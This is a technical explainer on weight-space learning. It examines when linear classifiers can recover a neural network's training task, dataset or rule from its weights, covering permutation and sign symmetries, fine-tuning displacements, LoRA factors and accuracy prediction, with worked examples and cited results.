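# Decoding tasks and rules from neural network weights with linear classifiers

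## What it means to decode a task from weights

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another, and people often call the whole list "weights". Training starts with initial values and adjusts them over many steps until the network does well on a set of examples, so the final values depend on those examples. Decoding a task from weights means trying to infer from these final values what the network was trained on or what it learned to do, without seeing the training data or running the network.

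The work belongs to weight-space learning, a young field that Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe as treating trained weights as a new kind of data. The motive is partly practical. The public repository Hugging Face hosts more than a million models, and Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, point out that most lack adequate documentation, so users often cannot tell what a model is good for. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, also wanted to improve security by detecting networks in which somebody has planted a hidden behaviour. The scientific motive is harder to satisfy. If a very simple classifier can recover the task from the weights, that should reveal something about how training stores a task in a network.

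### From a network to a data point

In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) use one of the simplest ways to turn a network into a vector. They list each layer's weights, followed by its biases (constants that the layer adds to its sums), and join the lists in layer order. A network with 20,000 parameters becomes a point in a 20,000-dimensional space. They did this for 16,000 small image classifiers, each trained under randomly chosen conditions, and then trained other classifiers to predict those conditions from the vectors.

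Decoding a task from weights involves two levels of machine learning. The networks under study are the subject networks, and the classifier that takes their parameters as input is the weight decoder. A labelled collection of subject networks is a model population, or model zoo. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the problem as using models f₁ to fₙ, with labels y₁ to yₙ, to learn a classifier that predicts a model's label.

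Clemens's population, for example, contains 41,000 subject networks. Each is a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, and has 4,364 parameters. It imitates one of five simple machines, each of which produces eight output signals based on the on-off signals it has received so far. Each network's weight vector is labeled with the name of the machine it imitates, such as "ParityMachine".

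A linear weight decoder does the least that a classifier can do with such a vector. It multiplies every weight by a coefficient of its own and adds up the results. For one weight matrix W the formula is:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ + b

Here Wᵢⱼ is the subject network's weight in row i and column j, Aᵢⱼ is the coefficient the decoder learned for that position, and b is a bias. The decoder outputs yes if the score is above zero and no otherwise. For several classes, it has a separate A for each and either picks the class with the highest score or outputs yes or no for each class. Horwitz and colleagues use this formula on a single layer, without the bias and with different letters.

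A decoder of this kind has one coefficient per weight per class. For one layer of a vision transformer, a standard type of image model, and 100 classes, the decoder of Horwitz and colleagues has 59 million coefficients, while their whole population contains 4,000 image classifiers. With so many more coefficients than networks, a linear classifier can fit almost any assignment of labels to its training networks, even a random one, so a good fit on those networks is not evidence that a property is decodable. A property is linearly decodable only if a weighted sum of parameters and a threshold predict it better than chance on subject networks that were not used to fit the classifier.

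In this formula, each weight contributes to the score independently of the others. If a property shows up only in the product of two weights, for example, no choice of A will capture it in general, though a more flexible decoder might.

### Weight decoders and activation probes

Interpretability researchers often fit linear classifiers to a network's activations (the values that the units of a layer take for a given input) rather than to its weights. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained such classifiers, called probes, to predict an image's class from the activations it produced. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general method, in which a probe can also predict properties that the network did not learn to predict. For example,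 a network that judges the sentiment of a text may carry information about parts of speech in its middle layers.

An activation probe uses the same arithmetic as a weight decoder but different data. It is trained on activations from one network, with at least one example per input, so a researcher with 50,000 labelled sentences has at least 50,000 examples. A weight decoder gets only one example per network, and each example requires a training run. That is why Clemens turned to more than 2,200 volunteers, whose home computers trained over 750,000 networks in total. An activation probe's labels describe inputs, while a weight decoder's labels describe networks, either their history or the function they compute. Within a single network, the seventeenth unit of a layer is the same unit for every input, so a coefficient attached to it keeps its meaning, but nothing guarantees that the seventeenth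 units of separately trained networks correspond.

Some experiments treat each network as one example, as weight decoding does, but they are not weight decoding because they require running the network. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) ran each of 36 language models on the same 200 neutral prompts and condensed the activations into one short vector per model. A classifier then predicted each model's training data from its vector.

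The word "probe" can be confusing here because it has a second meaning in the weight-space literature. Kahana and colleagues use it to mean an input. They optimise a set of inputs p₁ to pₖ, pass them through the subject network, and fit a classifier on the responses f(p₁) to f(pₖ). They liken this to studying an unknown program by running it instead of inspecting its code. "Learned query vector" is a less confusing name for such an input.

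Horwitz and colleagues send their query vectors through a single weight matrix rather than the whole network, so querying is also a way of inspecting the weights. The response of W to a vector u is Wu. A weighted sum of the entries of Wu, with coefficients vᵢ, is Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ uⱼ Wᵢⱼ, which is the decoder formula with Aᵢⱼ = vᵢuⱼ. Horwitz and colleagues prove that, if there are enough query vectors and the responses are processed linearly, querying the matrix and applying a linear decoder to its weights can express exactly the same functions.

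### Fine-tuning, adapters and the order of hidden units

Many subject networks start from trained weights rather than random numbers. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a network that has been trained at length on general data and trains it further on something narrower. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, the starting weights plus a change. The change, fine-tuned weights minus starting weights, is called the displacement or task vector. All models descended from one common ancestor by fine-tuning form a Model Tree.

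Full fine-tuning produces a change as large as the network itself. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap alternative that Hu and colleagues introduced. It freezes the starting matrix W₀ and learns only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W = W₀ + BA

(This A is LoRA's notation and is unrelated to the decoder's coefficients.) If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than either d or k. With d = k = 1,000 and r = 8, the two factors hold 16,000 numbers instead of the full change's million. B starts at zero, so BA is zero when training begins. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The smaller file is called a LoRA adapter.

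A decoder can take an adapter as input in more than one form. Horwitz and colleagues multiply the adapter's factors and use the full matrix BA. This avoids an ambiguity, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged. Rane computes 48 summary statistics from the adapter, such as the overall size of the change in each part of the network, and fits a linear classifier to those. Computing a size involves squares and a square root, so the classifier is linear in the statistics but not in the weights. Its successes therefore do not count as linear decodability in the strict sense.

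Weight vectors have a more basic ambiguity, because different vectors can represent the same function. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. The first unit multiplies x by 1 and the second multiplies it by −1, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 2 times the first unit's value plus 5 times the second's. Listing the incoming weights and then the outgoing ones gives the vector (1, −1, 2, 5). Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes the vector to (−1, 1, 5, 2) but leaves the function the same. An input of 3 still gives 6, and an input of −2 still gives 10. But a decoder whose score is just the first entry gives 1 for the original vector and −1 for the swapped one.

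This is permutation symmetry, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, trace to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen. A layer of n hidden units can be ordered in n! ways, so a layer of twelve has 479,001,600 possible orders. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the product of these factorials over all hidden layers as the minimum number of relabellings of an ordinary layered network. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes both this symmetry and a scaling symmetry, which applies to units of the kind in the example. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. Separately trained networks can differ in all these ways for reasons unrelated to the task, while models from one Model Tree vary less because they share a starting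 point.

### What researchers mean by "task"

Papers in this area say that they recover what a network "was trained on" or "does", and the phrase covers a good many things.

The decoded task can be the exact dataset a network learned from, as with one of the labels in Eilertsen and colleagues, which covers five standard image collections. It can also be a set of classes. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned each image model on a random 50 of the 100 categories in CIFAR100, and the decoder has to predict whether each category was included. Or the task can be a domain. Rane sorted 18 datasets into medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and narrative prose, then tested whether a classifier could identify the domain of a model trained on a dataset the classifier had not seen. Attributes of the training data are a further kind of label, and Rane cites work by Putterman and colleagues on predicting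 them from LoRA weights. A network's accuracy is not a task, but *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) uses the same set-up to predict it, with 120,000 networks.

Other labels describe what the network computes. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) trained small networks to follow one of two rules about strings of letters, either "one or more a's" or "an even number of a's, at least two", and used a nonlinear model, a transformer, to tell the two groups apart by their weights. The names of Clemens's machines are also labels of this kind. The last kind of label is the learning algorithm. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), "rule" means the procedure that updates the weights during training, not a rule that the trained network follows.

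Success in decoding one kind of label does not guarantee success with another. Two training runs on the same medical dataset may share traces of its vocabulary and format that no other medical dataset would leave. Using weight statistics, Rane identified the exact dataset every time, but identified the domain of an unseen dataset only 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Rane states that identifying the exact dataset is not evidence of domain learning.

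The gap between dataset and rule matters more, because a dataset does not determine the rule. Consider strings of brackets. One rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and another also requires them to nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies only the first. If no such string occurs in training, both rules fit the training data, and in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) models that had all seen the same 200,000 training strings could end up with either rule. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a similar case in natural language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions, but their scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on questions where subject and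 object change places, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Because the models shared a training dataset, a perfect dataset decoder would give all 100 the same label despite these differences.

The weights may still show which rule a model learned when the dataset label does not. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that text classifiers trained on the same data fall into separate clusters in weight space, and that on one task the models in one cluster behave as if word order did not matter while those in another rely on syntax. Predicting the dataset label from the weights does not test for this difference, because models trained on the same data have the same label.

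A decoder can label a rule correctly without recovering the rule's structure. Clemens has a second population of networks that imitate 100 randomly generated automata, machines that move between 16 internal states as symbols arrive. A decoder could name the right automaton every time without revealing which state leads to which. Recovering that structure, the states and the connections between them, is a different task from picking one name out of 100.

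Two networks can follow the same rule but use different procedures to carry it out. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways in which networks do modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 makes 2. In one, the network places both numbers on a circle and adds their angles. In the other, it averages the two points and gets the answer from the position of the midpoint. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies both, so whether two networks use the same procedure depends on how much detail the description includes.

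### Present, linear, used

There are three questions about each of these properties: whether the weights contain the information, whether they encode it linearly, and whether the network uses it in its computation.

As Atkinson notes, a network's weights and architecture fully specify what it does with every possible input, so together they must contain its input-output rule. They may not contain enough information to identify the dataset or learning algorithm, because two different training histories could in principle lead to the same weights.

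Linear decodability is a stronger requirement than the presence of information in the weights. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with a raw dump of the file's bytes. The dump holds more information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the danger in time to run. Similarly, a linear decoder can fail even when the weights contain all the information it needs, so the success of a more powerful decoder does not show that a linear one would work.

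The last question is whether a network uses the information that a decoder finds in it. Belinkov raises this question about activation probes and answers that a probe's accuracy cannot settle it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that the model never uses later. Weights can similarly hold traces of training. Eilertsen and colleagues found, for instance, that the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, shows up mostly in the biases of certain layers. Such a pattern correlates with a property of the training but is not the computation that produces the network's behaviour. High accuracy on unseen networks cannot show whether a decoder has found that computation or only a correlated pattern. To find out, a researcher has to change the weights that the decoder relies on and see whether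 the network's behaviour changes to match.

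## When a linear classifier can read weights, in theory

A linear weight decoder works most easily when different tasks lead to different average weights. With the parameters listed as w and the coefficients as a, the decoder's weighted sum is a·w and its score is a·w + b. The average score over all networks trained on task τ is

E[score | τ] = a·E[w | τ] + b

If two tasks have the same average weights, they have the same average score for every a. The decoder can then use only differences in the spread of the scores. Whether the average weights differ depends largely on how the weights were initialized.

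### Hidden units in no fixed order

Suppose each network starts from its own random weights, and all the hidden units in a layer have weights drawn from the same distribution. Every order of the units is then equally likely at the start, a property statisticians call exchangeability. Training preserves exchangeability because gradient descent applies the same formula to every unit. If two networks start with weights that differ only in the order of their hidden units and train on the same data, they still differ only in that order after training.

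Let Wⱼᵢ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j. For exchangeable units, the average of Wⱼᵢ on task τ is the same for every j, so call it mᵢ(τ). The layer's contribution to the mean score is

Σⱼ Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ mᵢ(τ) = Σᵢ (Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ) mᵢ(τ)

For each input, the decoder has a separate coefficient for every hidden unit, but only the sum of these coefficients affects the mean score. With two hidden units, coefficients of 3 and −1 give the same mean score as 1 and 1, but with more noise. Coefficients of 1 and −1 contribute zero to the mean for every task.

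*Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian et al., 2023) works out which linear functions of the weights stay the same when hidden units are reordered. These functions can use only the sum of the first-layer weights from each input, the sum of the last-layer weights to each output, the total of each weight matrix between hidden layers, the total of each hidden layer's biases, and the individual output biases. For a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and 10 outputs, that reduces 118,282 parameters to 807 usable numbers.

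Ten of those 807 are the output biases, which avoid this problem because the outputs have a fixed order. If output 3 stands for the digit 3 in every network, its bias means the same thing in every network. A classifier trained mostly on images of 3s will tend to have a high bias there, and a linear decoder can detect that. A network without hidden layers avoids the problem entirely, because each of its weights connects a particular input to a particular output and there are no hidden units to reorder.

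### Units that can change sign

Some networks have a further symmetry that rules out even the sums. The activation function tanh satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so negating a hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Tran, Tran-Huu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* that reordering and sign flips are the only invertible linear changes that have the same effect whether applied before or after tanh. For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the corresponding changes are reordering and multiplication by positive numbers.

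A symmetry of the function equalises the average weights only if the starting distribution and the training procedure share it. Standard random initialisations are symmetric around zero, so a tanh unit and its negated version are equally likely at the start, and gradient descent keeps them negatives of each other. Every hidden bias and every weight into or out of a hidden unit therefore averages zero, whatever the task. Only the output biases can have means that differ between tasks.

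A linear decoder can still beat chance if the tasks' scores differ in spread. For example, if the scores for two equally common tasks follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, assigning every score above 1.57 to the task with the wider spread gives about 62% accuracy. In a tanh network with one hidden layer, flipping the signs of all the hidden units at once negates every parameter except the output biases, so a decoder that ignores those biases has scores spread symmetrically around the same centre for both tasks. Wherever the threshold lies, at least one task has no more than half its networks on the correct side. Even if the decoder gets every network from the other task right, its accuracy on two equally common tasks cannot exceed 75%.

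In ReLU networks, mean weights can differ between tasks because flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights changes what the network computes. For example, some networks might be trained to output 5 for every input and others to output −5. ReLU activations are never negative, so when the output starts near zero, training increases the outgoing weight of every active unit in the first group and decreases it in the second. The sum of the outgoing weights then separates the tasks regardless of the units' order. With tanh, a unit's activation is as likely to be negative as positive over random initialisations, so these changes average out. A ReLU network does compute the same function if a unit's incoming weights are multiplied by a positive constant and its outgoing weights are divided by it, but this symmetry does not equalise the means because ordinary random initialisation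 does not make all such rescalings equally likely.

### Norms and Gram matrices

Squares and products of weights can survive both reordering and sign flips. The sum of squares Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ², for example, is the same in any order and with any signs. The Gram matrix WᵀW extends this to pairs of inputs. Its entry for inputs i and k is

(WᵀW)ᵢₖ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ Wⱼₖ

If P is a matrix that reorders hidden units or flips their signs, PᵀP is the identity matrix, so (PW)ᵀ(PW) = WᵀPᵀPW = WᵀW.

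For example, suppose a hidden unit has two inputs. Its incoming weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability on task X, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability on task Y. On both tasks, each weight averages zero and its square is always 1, so neither the means nor the sizes of the individual weights distinguish the tasks. The product of the two weights does, since it is always 1 for X and −1 for Y. A linear decoder on the raw weights can reach the 75% ceiling by adding the two weights and labeling any total above 1 as task X, which classifies every Y network and half the X networks correctly.

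A linear classifier on Gram entries is quadratic in the weights, so it is not strictly a linear weight decoder. Using Gram entries also has limits between two hidden layers. There, the columns of W belong to hidden units too, so reordering those units reorders the entries of WᵀW, though the overall size of the matrix stays the same.

More flexible decoders can respect the symmetry without this restriction to sums and squares. Navon and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a network built to ignore unit order can approximate any sufficiently smooth property of the function a subject network computes. Some order-independent properties of the weights depend on more than that function. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) shows that such decoders cannot approximate every order-independent property in general, but can if the input weights satisfy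 an extra condition.

The difference is large in practice. Navon and colleagues trained small networks from separate random seeds, each to reproduce one image of a handwritten digit, then trained decoders to identify the digit from the weights. A standard nonlinear network that took the flattened weights as input was right 17.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same decoder reached 59.0% after an algorithm matched the hidden units across networks, and a decoder built to ignore the units' order reached 85.7%. The weights contained the information, but the standard decoder's flexibility alone was not enough to extract it. Tran and colleagues got only 10.6% accuracy from flattened weights on another collection of digit networks.

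### One step from a shared start

Models in a Model Tree avoid the permutation problem because they all start from the same weights, w₀, so each hidden unit starts out the same in every model. Consistent with this, Horwitz and colleagues found that a linear decoder did well on networks with shared starting weights and was near chance on networks with different starting weights.

The simplest case is a single step of gradient descent. The gradient g of a task's loss at w₀ lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction:

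w = w₀ − ηg

*The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that for two tasks with gradients g₁ and g₂, the starting weights cancel, so the weights after one step differ by −η(g₁ − g₂), where η is the learning rate. The class means therefore differ whenever the gradients do.

Networks trained on the same task will still vary if each uses a different random batch of examples. Suppose that batch noise has covariance matrix Σ, which records how noisy each entry of the gradient is and how the errors move together. The weights then have covariance η²Σ. A good decoder should put the most weight where the tasks differ a lot relative to the noise. The standard way to do this, Fisher's linear discriminant, maximises the squared gap between the mean scores divided by the variance of the scores:

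(a·δ)² / (aᵀCa), where δ = −η(g₁ − g₂) and C = η²Σ

The maximum is at a = C⁻¹δ or any multiple of it. Up to sign and scale, the best direction is therefore Σ⁻¹(g₁ − g₂), the gradient difference corrected for noise. If the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance for both tasks, no nonlinear classifier can do better.

For example, suppose the gradients differ by 1 in each of two weights, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in one weight and 3 in the other. The best coefficients have the ratio 1 to 1/9 and give about 70% accuracy, while equal coefficients give 62%. The learning rate does not affect accuracy, because it scales the gap and the noise equally. A larger batch improves accuracy, because it reduces the noise without changing the gap. With real networks, a researcher has to estimate Σ, and if there are fewer networks than parameters, the estimate has no inverse unless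 it is simplified in some way.

A similar argument explains why a linear decoder suits lists of training categories. Suppose that each network trains on 50 of 100 categories, and that a category contributes the same gradient g_c whichever others accompany it. After one step the displacement is

w − w₀ = −(η/50) Σ_c z_c g_c

where z_c is 1 if category c was included and 0 if not. As long as no category's gradient is a weighted sum of the others, there is a list of coefficients a for which a·g_c is 1 for one chosen category and 0 for the other 99. The score then depends only on whether that category was included. The decoder can do this because the categories' effects simply add up.

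### Longer training

Under plain gradient descent, the displacement after many steps is still a sum of gradients, multiplied by −η. But each new gradient comes from a different point, and after the first step the models for different tasks are no longer at the same point. After two steps,

w − w₀ ≈ −2ηg + η²Hg

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The correction Hg appears because the first step changes the gradient that determines the second.

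*Task Vector Descent* (2026) uses this correction to show that scaling down a displacement differs from training with a smaller learning rate. Halving the displacement halves both terms above, whereas halving the learning rate halves the gradient term and quarters the correction.

According to *Model Merging* (2026), the one-step description is exact after one epoch (one pass through the data) of gradient descent, when the displacement is proportional to the gradient. In later epochs, the error is of order η². *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) includes a proof by induction over epochs. The first-epoch result is exact only if the whole epoch's gradient is evaluated at the starting weights, but training on small batches changes the weights within the epoch. On several vision benchmarks, *Model Merging* found that the first epoch's gradient dominated fine-tuning in both size and direction,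 and that combining models after one epoch worked as well as combining fully trained ones.

That makes the one-step account a reasonable first approximation for fine-tuned vision models, though Shin and colleagues leave open whether it holds for long schedules, several stages of training and adaptive optimisers. Adam, a widely used adaptive optimiser, departs from it at the first step, which moves each weight by about the same amount and uses little more than the sign of its gradient. Linear decoding can still succeed in such cases if the class means differ enough, but the difference between them need not point along g₁ − g₂.

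### Four teachers

A very small network shows which properties of a rule a linear decoder can recover. It has one linear unit, which computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A "teacher" computes the correct answers, t₁x₁ + t₂x₂, where t₁ and t₂ are each +1 or −1. The inputs are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1.

With squared loss, ½(output − answer)², the average loss is ½[(w₁ − t₁)² + (w₂ − t₂)²] and its gradient is w − t. One step of gradient descent therefore produces the displacement η(t − w₀). If all networks start from w₀ = (0.3, −0.2) and η is 0.1, the results are:

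| Teacher | Displacement | Trained weights | Do the signs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (0.07, 0.12) | (0.37, −0.08) | Yes |
| (+1, −1) | (0.07, −0.08) | (0.37, −0.28) | No |
| (−1, +1) | (−0.13, 0.12) | (0.17, −0.08) | No |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.13, −0.08) | (0.17, −0.28) | Yes |

A linear classifier can decode each of the teacher's signs, because the first entry of the displacement is positive exactly when t₁ is +1, and the second exactly when t₂ is +1. With batch noise, the signs are still linearly decodable, but less reliably. If the noise in each gradient entry is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a decoder gets each sign right about 84% of the time.

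No linear classifier can get "the signs agree" right for all four displacements, even though the weights determine the answer. The displacements are the corners of a rectangle, with the two "yes" corners diagonally opposite each other. The two "yes" displacements add up to (−0.06, 0.04), and so do the two "no" displacements. Any linear score therefore has the same total over the "yes" corners as over the "no" corners. A perfect decoder would need both "yes" scores above zero and both "no" scores at or below zero, which would make the totals different.

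A linear classifier can get at most three of the four right, by separating one corner from the rest. Guessing would get 50%, so a score modestly above that does not show that a linear decoder can represent the property. The usual fitting methods would not find even this solution. When all four teachers are equally common, the "yes" and "no" groups have the same mean, so ordinary logistic regression sets both coefficients to zero.

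A decoder that uses the product of the two displacement entries classifies every case correctly, since the product is positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ. Longer training does not help the linear decoder, because the displacement after T steps is (1 − (1 − η)ᵀ)(t − w₀), where the superscript T is an exponent. The rectangle therefore grows but keeps its shape.

A linear decoder with four scores, one per teacher, can also identify the teacher perfectly, because a straight line can separate any one corner from the other three. Someone with a list of the teachers could then look up whether the signs agree, but the relation between the signs would come from the lookup rather than the decoder.

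### Subtracting a common reference

The displacement seems a better input than the raw weights, since it leaves out everything the models had in common at the start. But for a linear decoder with a bias, subtracting a fixed reference r changes nothing about which classifiers are possible:

a·(w − r) + b = a·w + (b − a·r)

Subtracting the same vector r from every model's weights does not change the best accuracy a linear classifier can achieve. Any linear classifier on the resulting displacements can be converted into one on the raw weights that makes the same predictions, and vice versa, by keeping the coefficients and changing the bias. This holds whether r is the pretrained weights, the average of the trained models or a random vector.

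Any gain from using displacements instead of raw weights must therefore come from how the fitting procedure chooses among the possible classifiers. Suppose one weight, w, is 10.01 for one task and 9.99 for another. The score 100(w − 10) separates them. Computing it from the displacement w − 10 takes a coefficient of 100 and a bias of 0, but computing it from the raw weight takes a bias of −1,000. Gradient descent starting from zero may take a long time to reach that bias, and a penalty on large biases may prevent it from doing so. If the penalty applies only to the coefficients and the fitting runs to its optimum, the two inputs give identical classifiers.

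Real fine-tuned models can be almost this lopsided. In the layers that Shin and colleagues used, the distance from the pretrained weights to the average fine-tuned weights was 1.6% to 4.0% of the size of the pretrained weights. Subtracting a reference improved their predictions, but their decoder rescales each network's responses and applies a ReLU, so the equivalence does not hold for the whole decoder. They also tried a freely learned offset that could express everything the subtracted reference could, and it did worse. This too suggests that subtraction helps the fitting procedure rather than widening the choice of classifiers.

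Subtracting the initial weights can matter more for a nonlinear decoder than for a linear one. In the four-teacher example, the product of the displacement entries shows whether the signs agree, but the product of the raw weights after one step is negative for all four teachers.

Gram matrices are a less obvious case. If Δ is the displacement of a weight matrix from W₀, then

WᵀW − W₀ᵀW₀ = W₀ᵀΔ + ΔᵀW₀ + ΔᵀΔ

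The terms W₀ᵀΔ and ΔᵀW₀ are linear in Δ, so a linear classifier on them can't express anything that a linear classifier on Δ couldn't. Only ΔᵀΔ contains products of displacements, and it is small when the weights have moved little. Gram matrices therefore add much less to what a linear classifier can express when networks stay near a shared starting point than when they start from different points.

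The equivalence also assumes that every network has the same reference. If each network has its own starting point, subtracting it removes a different vector from each and can eliminate a lot of noise. The permutation obstacle remains, however, because the displacements of exchangeable units are also exchangeable. The mean score therefore still depends only on coefficients summed over units.

### The two factors of a LoRA update

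LoRA adapters can share a base model, but their two factors, B and A, have an ambiguity of their own. For any invertible r by r matrix G, where r is the adapter's rank,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

The factors BG and G⁻¹A therefore describe exactly the same update as B and A. G can double one factor and halve the other, and it can also reorder the r components, flip their signs or mix them. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, contrast this with ordinary permutation symmetry. Adapters generally cannot reorder the base model's units, because the base model fixes their order.

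The consequences for a linear decoder that takes the raw factors as input are similar to those for tanh networks. Training normally starts with B at zero and A at random values symmetric around zero. Negating the initial A negates both trained factors, so if each adapter starts from a fresh random A, every entry of both factors averages zero on every task.

The product does not have this problem. Let g now be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, and let A₀ be the starting value of A. The first step leaves A unchanged, because B is zero, and changes B to −ηgA₀ᵀ. The update is then

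BA = −ηgA₀ᵀA₀

If the entries of A₀ are independent with variance s², the average of A₀ᵀA₀ is rs² times the identity matrix, so the average update is −ηrs²g. A linear decoder needs the gradient difference between tasks, and multiplying out the factors restores it. If all the adapters share one A₀, a linear decoder can also use the raw entries of B, since their means then differ between tasks whose gradients give different values of gA₀ᵀ.

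Putterman and colleagues also found this contrast when they used nonlinear decoders. They fine-tuned 2,046 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion on different subsets of ten image classes, then predicted which classes each adapter had been trained on. Accuracy was 49.6%, about chance, with the flattened factors and 88.9% with their multiplied-out product.

The product is large, however, and there is a more compact way to remove the ambiguity. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, convert the factors into a standard form without computing the full matrix:

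1. Write B as Q_B R_B and Aᵀ as Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and each R is a small r by r matrix. This is called a QR decomposition.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ, so that BA = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to M, which splits it into r pairs of directions, each with a strength called a singular value.
4. Multiply the directions by Q_B and Q_A to get the corresponding output and input directions of BA.

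For example, if r = 1, B = (3, 4)ᵀ and A = (0, 2), the output direction is (0.6, 0.8), the input direction is (0, 1) and the singular value is 5 × 2 = 10. The factors (6, 8)ᵀ and (0, 1) give the same three results. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8, the number of operations grows roughly with (4,096 + 4,096) × 8², which is about half a million. Forming BA would take 134 million multiplications.

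A little ambiguity remains. Negating both directions in a pair leaves their product unchanged, so the method needs a rule for choosing signs, such as making the largest entry of the output direction positive. Pairs with equal singular values can also mix with each other.

Keeping only the singular values would avoid the sign problem but lose essential information, because negating B reverses the whole update without changing any singular value. Singular values measure the strength of an update, which can indicate how much data went into it without showing what the data contained. Putterman and colleagues got only 65.6% accuracy from singular values when predicting which classes were in the training data. But singular values were their best input for predicting how many classes there were, at 73.1% compared with 31.6% for the full product.

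The standard form is computed with singular value decomposition, which is nonlinear, so a linear classifier applied to the resulting directions and singular values is not, in general, a linear classifier of the update BA. The multiplied-out product BA is the safer input for a strict test of linear decodability.

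## Networks trained from separate random starts

Three studies from 2020 trained large populations of networks from random weights instead of fine-tuning a shared ancestor. Because of reordering and sign flips, a linear decoder should find little in the raw weights of such networks. The studies still recovered a network's accuracy, its training dataset and settings, or the algorithm that updated its weights, mostly by using nonlinear predictors or by replacing the weights with summary statistics. None of them tried to recover the rule a network had learned. Later work showed that linear decoders of raw weights do much better when networks share starting points, and shared starting points may have helped in at least one of the 2020 populations.

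### Predicting a network's accuracy

*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* describes 119,981 small image classifiers, about 30,000 for each of four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). Each is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights called filters across an image, and has 4,970 parameters. The Google team chose the training settings at random, including the optimiser, the learning rate, the activation function (ReLU or tanh) and the method for drawing the starting weights. The team then tried to predict each network's test accuracy, the share of unseen images it classifies correctly.

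The predictors used either the raw parameters or 56 statistics. For each layer's weights, and separately for its biases, the statistics were the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles. The linear predictor took a weighted sum of these inputs and squashed it into the range from 0 to 1. The team compared it with a neural network and with boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. For each image collection, the team fitted the predictors on 15,000 networks and tested them on the rest, using this score:

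R² = 1 − (predictor's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of the best constant guess)

A perfect predictor scores 1, a constant guess scores 0, and anything worse than a constant scores below 0.

| Image collection | Linear, raw weights | Linear, layer statistics | Trees, raw weights | Trees, layer statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.988 | 0.993 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.733 | 0.804 | 0.989 | 0.993 |
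| CIFAR-10 | 0.662 | 0.727 | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| SVHN | 0.786 | 0.852 | 0.971 | 0.986 |

The neural network scored between 0.931 and 0.993. The linear predictor did far better than a constant prediction, but with raw CIFAR-10 weights it left 34% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, compared with 3% for the trees.

Much of the linear signal was in the last layer, whose outputs have the same order in every network. On MNIST, that layer's 170 parameters alone gave an R² of 0.808. On CIFAR-10, they gave a higher R² alone (0.707) than with all the other parameters (0.662). A linear predictor can give the other parameters coefficients of zero, so the lower score must come from the fitting. With thousands more coefficients to fit, the predictor probably overfit the networks it was trained on.

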